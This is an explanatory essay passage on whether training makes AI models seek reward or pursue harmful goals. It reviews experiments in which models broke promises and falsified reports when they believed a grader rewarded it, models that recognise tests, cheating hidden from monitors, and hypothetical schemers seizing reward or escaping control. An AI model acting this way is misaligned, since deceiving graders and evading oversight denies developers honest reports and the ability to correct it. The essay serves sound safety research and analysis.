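In language models, the best-studied unintended goal is reward. During training, an automated process called a *grader* scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers want, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish them by changing what a model believes.

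The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts. Some described a grader that preferred one style of programming, and others described users or company leaders who preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped. If each copy uses the style its documents said the grader preferred more than the other copy does, the model is acting on its beliefs about the grader. The opposing preference matters because, without it, a helpful model might adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users liked it too.

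They first checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tests.

They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, which was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. For each stage they trained 36 altered versions and tested them on 14 kinds of programming task. Models from later stages sided with the grader more often against users, company leaders and a fictional European law. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

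Another test concerned honesty. Two copies of the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish their task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader wanted finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of about 300 trials in which each copy broke its promise.

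| Stage of training | Believed the grader wanted finished tasks | Believed the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was honest mainly when it believed honesty scored well. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

This is good causal evidence because the experimenters changed the belief and the behaviour changed with it. It is less clear how general the result is. On the programming tasks, the increase was pronounced in two of the four main sets of tests and mixed in the other two, and Højmark and colleagues do not know why. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This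 suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result.

The variety of the training may be part of the reason. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

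The reasoning resembles the earlier choice between tuning fixed responses and building a search procedure. Suppose training consists of 100,000 attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works for only one kind can be practiced in 10,000 attempts if there are ten kinds, but in only 100 if there are 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader wants can be practiced in all 100,000, regardless of the number of kinds. Using a toy model of this competition, *Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is diverse enough. In that model, diversity must grow by a roughly constant factor for each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking. So diverse training, which makes planners more likely, may also make them more likely to plan for reward.

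Seeking reward is still very different from aiming at a one-off catastrophe, since a model that wants a high score on its present task has no obvious reason to cause one. Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish models that want reward for itself from models that want it for some further purpose, as Carlsmith's schemers do. They suggest that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize control of the reward process, which would make the people who run it an obstacle. The model would then have a reason to cause large-scale harm, but their experiments only show models breaking rules within a task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a wider family of motives that would do well under training, and describes it as far from certain that any of them will arise.

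### Practising restraint

An optimist can apply the argument about planning to restraint as well. Developers can give a model thousands of simulated chances to cause a disaster and reward it for declining them. A real chance would then be a familiar kind of case with new details, as the next forest fire is to someone who has seen others. Anyone who thinks planning carries over to unprecedented goals needs a reason to think restraint doesn't carry over to unprecedented harms. Good conduct does seem to generalise to some extent, since models rewarded for truthfulness and caution in realistic situations also improve on most tests from outside the training data.

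This is a strong reply, and it means that the absence of the catastrophe from training doesn't show that training did nothing to prevent it. But planning has an advantage over restraint in a new situation, because when a plan rests on a mistake, something usually goes wrong, and the planner can notice and try again. A model that misjudges which outcomes are harmful may see every step of its plan succeed. Only people can correct that mistake, and they must be alive and in control to do so.

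The number of tests also matters. Suppose a model declines all of 10,000 independent simulated opportunities. A model that fails three times in every 10,000 would produce the same clean record about 5% of the time, so the tests cannot confidently exclude that failure rate. If it then met 10,000 real opportunities, the probability of at least one failure would be

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 95%

This would be an excellent safety record for most products, because the manufacturer could investigate the first failure and prevent the next, but after a failure that kills everyone, no one would be left to do that.

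The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in reality, and it may not. Højmark and colleagues quote reasoning in which one model chose the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that choice, and another identified the grader's stated preference as a trap. They picked these examples for clarity, so they do not show how common such reasoning is. But they also cite earlier work in which training against scheming generalised significantly worse when models were more aware of their graders. Anthropic's own risk assessment lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

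If a model can recognise a test, "avoid disasters" and "avoid disasters whenever this might be a test" earn the same rewards. The CoinRun experimenters faced a similar problem, but they could separate their two goals by moving the coin. Developers would need training episodes in which a disaster could really happen.

Hu and colleagues warn that penalising a model during training when a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They propose directing what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of weights, which the developers delete afterwards. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheating that the monitor could not detect, but they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

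Uncertainty about tests can also help developers. Carlsmith suggests making real opportunities to escape hard to distinguish from traps. If only one apparent opportunity in 1,000 is real and a schemer cannot tell which, acting on one will expose it 999 times out of 1,000, so it does better to keep behaving well. This protection depends on developers deceiving the model rather than on the model's values, and it weakens as models get better at spotting traps. Simulated harms therefore give good reason to expect restraint when a model cannot distinguish a situation from its training, but much less reason when it recognises a real opportunity.

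### The weakest step

On present evidence, the weakest step in the argument is the claim that training itself could make a catastrophe a model's goal. Experiments have found models that pursue the wrong recurring goal, such as reaching the end of a level or getting a high score, but none has found a trained system with a one-off goal of its own. The break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to the idea that models will do harm as a means to a goal, though the harm there fell far short of a catastrophe. If a person supplies the goal, the argument no longer has this weakness, and safety depends on whether the model refuses, whether other safeguards hold and whether the model is capable of the task.

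Limited capability seems to have been the main protection in mid-2026. Anthropic argued in its Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

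The review is limited as an independent check because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research. That November review also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such outside assessments are recent, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise on AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

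Models' limited capability is reassuring only for now, because the length of task they can complete is doubling every few months. The lack of any demonstrated catastrophic goal would be more lasting reassurance if researchers had good ways to look for one. But a scheming model would try to pass the same tests as an honest one, so not having found one so far is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for an ordinary fault.
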